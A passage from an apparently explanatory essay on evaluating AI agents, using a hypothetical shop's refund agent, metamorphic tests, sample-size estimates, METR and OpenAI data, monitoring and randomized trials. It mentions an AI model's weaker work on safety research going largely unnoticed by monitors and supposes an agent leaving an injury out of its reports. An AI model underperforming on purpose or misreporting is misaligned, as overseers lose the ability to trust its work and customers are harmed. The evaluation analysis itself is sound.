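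This works like a metamorphic test, except that the tester changes the stated purpose of the work and expects the quality to stay the same. The shop could give its agent the same 12 tickets twice, saying once that the kettle comes from an outside supplier and once that it is the shop's own brand. Reviewers who don't know which is which would then grade the reports. If the own-brand reports mention the scald less often, the agent is probably biased in the shop's favor.

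With the usual false-positive and false-negative rates, this comparison needs about 490 independent items for each description to tell 10% from 16%, and more if several items come from the same task. Like other metamorphic tests, the comparison would also miss a fault that affects both versions equally, such as playing down injuries regardless of who made the kettle.

### Evidence from real use

The main weakness of every test so far is that somebody chose the tasks, and records of real work avoid this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so the overall rate would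 be a poor guide to either job.

METR's newest horizon suggests a leading model should succeed about half the time on checkable tasks of up to 27 hours, roughly ten times as long. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam found a larger gap using internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. I would treat all these ratios as rough, because the tasks, models and criteria for success differ. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, and may give the agent the awkward ones or keep those for themselves. But the gap is in the same direction as the one METR's maintainers found.

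Monitoring can cover every conversation, and it reveals requests that no tester thought of. For the shop, it could count duplicate refunds, payments that staff had to reverse, and customers who wrote again within a week. But real requests come without reference answers, so monitoring mainly finds faults that it was set up to detect or that leave a visible trace. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research. A report that leaves out the scald would also look normal, so monitoring could miss it.

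User corrections are closer to a human grade. If the manager changes "7 of the 12 tickets" to "5" before forwarding a report, the shop has found a false pass and can turn it into a new task. The size of the edits also helps to separate a report that needs two minutes of work from one that needs an hour, while METR's reviewers could only estimate the time needed. Uncorrected reports are harder to interpret. The manager may have found nothing wrong, been too busy to open the tickets, or given up on the agent and written a new report from scratch. Counting all of these as successes would make the agent look best with its least attentive readers. The shop can check by having someone review a random sample of the uncorrected reports.

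Neither kind of record shows whether the shop is better off with the agent than without it. To find out, the shop needs a controlled comparison that randomly assigns who gets the agent. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers who knew their projects very well, and found that they worked more slowly when they could use AI. This surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Time spent checking and repairing code that passes its tests may explain part of the slowdown, though the review studies don't prove it. Models have improved enormously since, so the trial is a poor guide to how today's agents would affect the same developers' work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists newer work, including estimates of time saved based on coding agents' transcripts.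 These estimates are quicker to produce than a trial, but someone has to guess how long the work would have taken without the agent.

The shop could randomly assign incoming refund requests to the agent or an employee, then compare costs, delays and the share of cases that customers reopen. If customers reopen 10% of the employees' cases, the shop would need about 3,800 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12% with the agent. It may have replaced the model by the time it has collected that many. Even a trial of that size could easily miss a fault that affects one customer in 10,000. Customers who don't notice that they got 4.80 euros instead of 48.00 won't reopen their cases either, so the code check on the refund has to catch those errors.
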